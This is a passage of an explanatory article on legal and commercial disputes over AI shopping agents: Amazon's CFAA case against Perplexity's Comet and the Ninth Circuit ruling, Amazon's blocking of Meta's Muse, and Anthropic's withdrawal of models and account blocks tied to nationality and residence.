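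Perplexity called the lawsuit bullying. It said that Comet kept passwords on the user's own device and that easier shopping should bring Amazon more sales. It also claimed that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). On appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon also wanted to promote its own AI tools, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

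Amazon's complaint lends some support to the point about advertising. Amazon said that advertisers pay only when humans see their ads, so it had to spend money filtering out Comet's visits. An agent that goes straight to a product also skips the sponsored results. Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025. The security risk is also real, and it gives a shop a good reason to want to know when an agent is using a customer's account, but it is a weaker reason to ban every agent.

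### The courts ask who visited the store

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

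On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. The browser runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's page. The assistant sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction, such as which button to press, and the browser carries it out. On this description, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

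The CFAA concerns access by a person, and the judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers. They held that the assistant is a tool, however advanced. They also noted that the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so courts should resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation could have exposed its own customers to prosecution for using Comet. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

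The ruling does not give agents a general right to enter websites. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision but warned that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet". In comments published with the article, the law professor Eric Goldman pointed to a footnote in which the court said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon might therefore close a customer's account for using Comet, even if it cannot stop Perplexity under the CFAA.

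Goldman saw a difficult choice for the law. People may break rules they have never read just by browsing if courts enforce every ban a website writes, but owners lose a way to stop visitors they have clearly refused if courts ignore such bans. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* records that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

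Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened owners' control over "potentially destructive AI agents" entering their systems (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon alleges that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If the allegation concerns how Comet connects to Amazon and is true, it could undermine the August ruling, which rests on Perplexity's description of that connection.

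### Amazon blocks Meta's Muse

The previous evening, Amazon had started to block another agent, Meta's Muse, which had launched a few days earlier and could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta declined. Users then began to see a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

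Amazon said that Meta had not told it Muse would use its store, that Muse did not identify itself, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it uses them from secure storage. Both statements could be true, since a system can store a password without showing it to the AI model, but neither establishes how safe the storage is.

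Meta may have a weaker legal position than Perplexity. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so Meta's computers presumably connect to Amazon's directly. After the Ninth Circuit's decision, Wilson Sonsini advises agent companies to avoid that arrangement. Agent companies now have a legal reason to run their agents on customers' own machines, which will also make the agents harder for websites to distinguish from ordinary browsers.

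Amazon has restricted agents and crawlers run by most of its large rivals. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November that Amazon had added rules against two more OpenAI programs, including ChatGPT-User, after earlier measures against Meta, Google and Perplexity. Many other shops want agents to buy from them. A payments consultant quoted by PPC Land said in 2025 that almost all the merchants his firm spoke to were "very keen to engage" with agents. Amazon can refuse them because shoppers will usually come to it anyway, but a smaller shop might lose the sale.

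### When the AI developer withdraws the model

An agent also depends on the company that supplies its AI model. If that company switches off the model or closes the customer's account, the agent stops working on every website at once.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's non-American employees, according to *Anthropic told to shut down flagship AI models for foreign users* (Nordqvist, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including American customers the order was not meant to exclude, presumably because it could not quickly separate Americans from foreigners. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic called the government's action disproportionate.

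This was a formal order, unlike the informal official pressure on Amazon over WikiLeaks. Anthropic could say openly who had required the shutdown and could criticise the decision while complying. Its customers did not have the same clarity about the account closures that followed in the autumn.

From 1 October, users in Russia reported that Anthropic had blocked their Claude accounts. One was Roman Maresov, head of e-commerce at the Russian technology company Yandex, who published the letter he received. In its letters, Anthropic cited suspicious signals that pointed to a breach of its rules, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). Another user said he had paid $200 a month for more than a year. By the end of the month, users were reporting that they had lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian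 documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026).

The letters give a reason too general for customers to know what to correct. A person might have connected from Russia, used a Russian passport while living elsewhere, or done something unrelated to either. The evidence is also mainly users' own accounts, which cannot show how many people Anthropic blocked or whether nationality alone was enough for a block.

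Anthropic's updated policy, in force since 12 November, more clearly excludes people and businesses in unsupported places, including China, from using Claude, along with companies elsewhere that are controlled from those places. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) found that some users reported losing their accounts after an identity check with a Chinese passport, while others could still use Claude. This would fit a rule based on where a person lives, but it could also mean that Anthropic applies the rule unevenly. If residence is the test, proof of address should be enough for a customer living in a supported country to recover an account, but it might not be otherwise.
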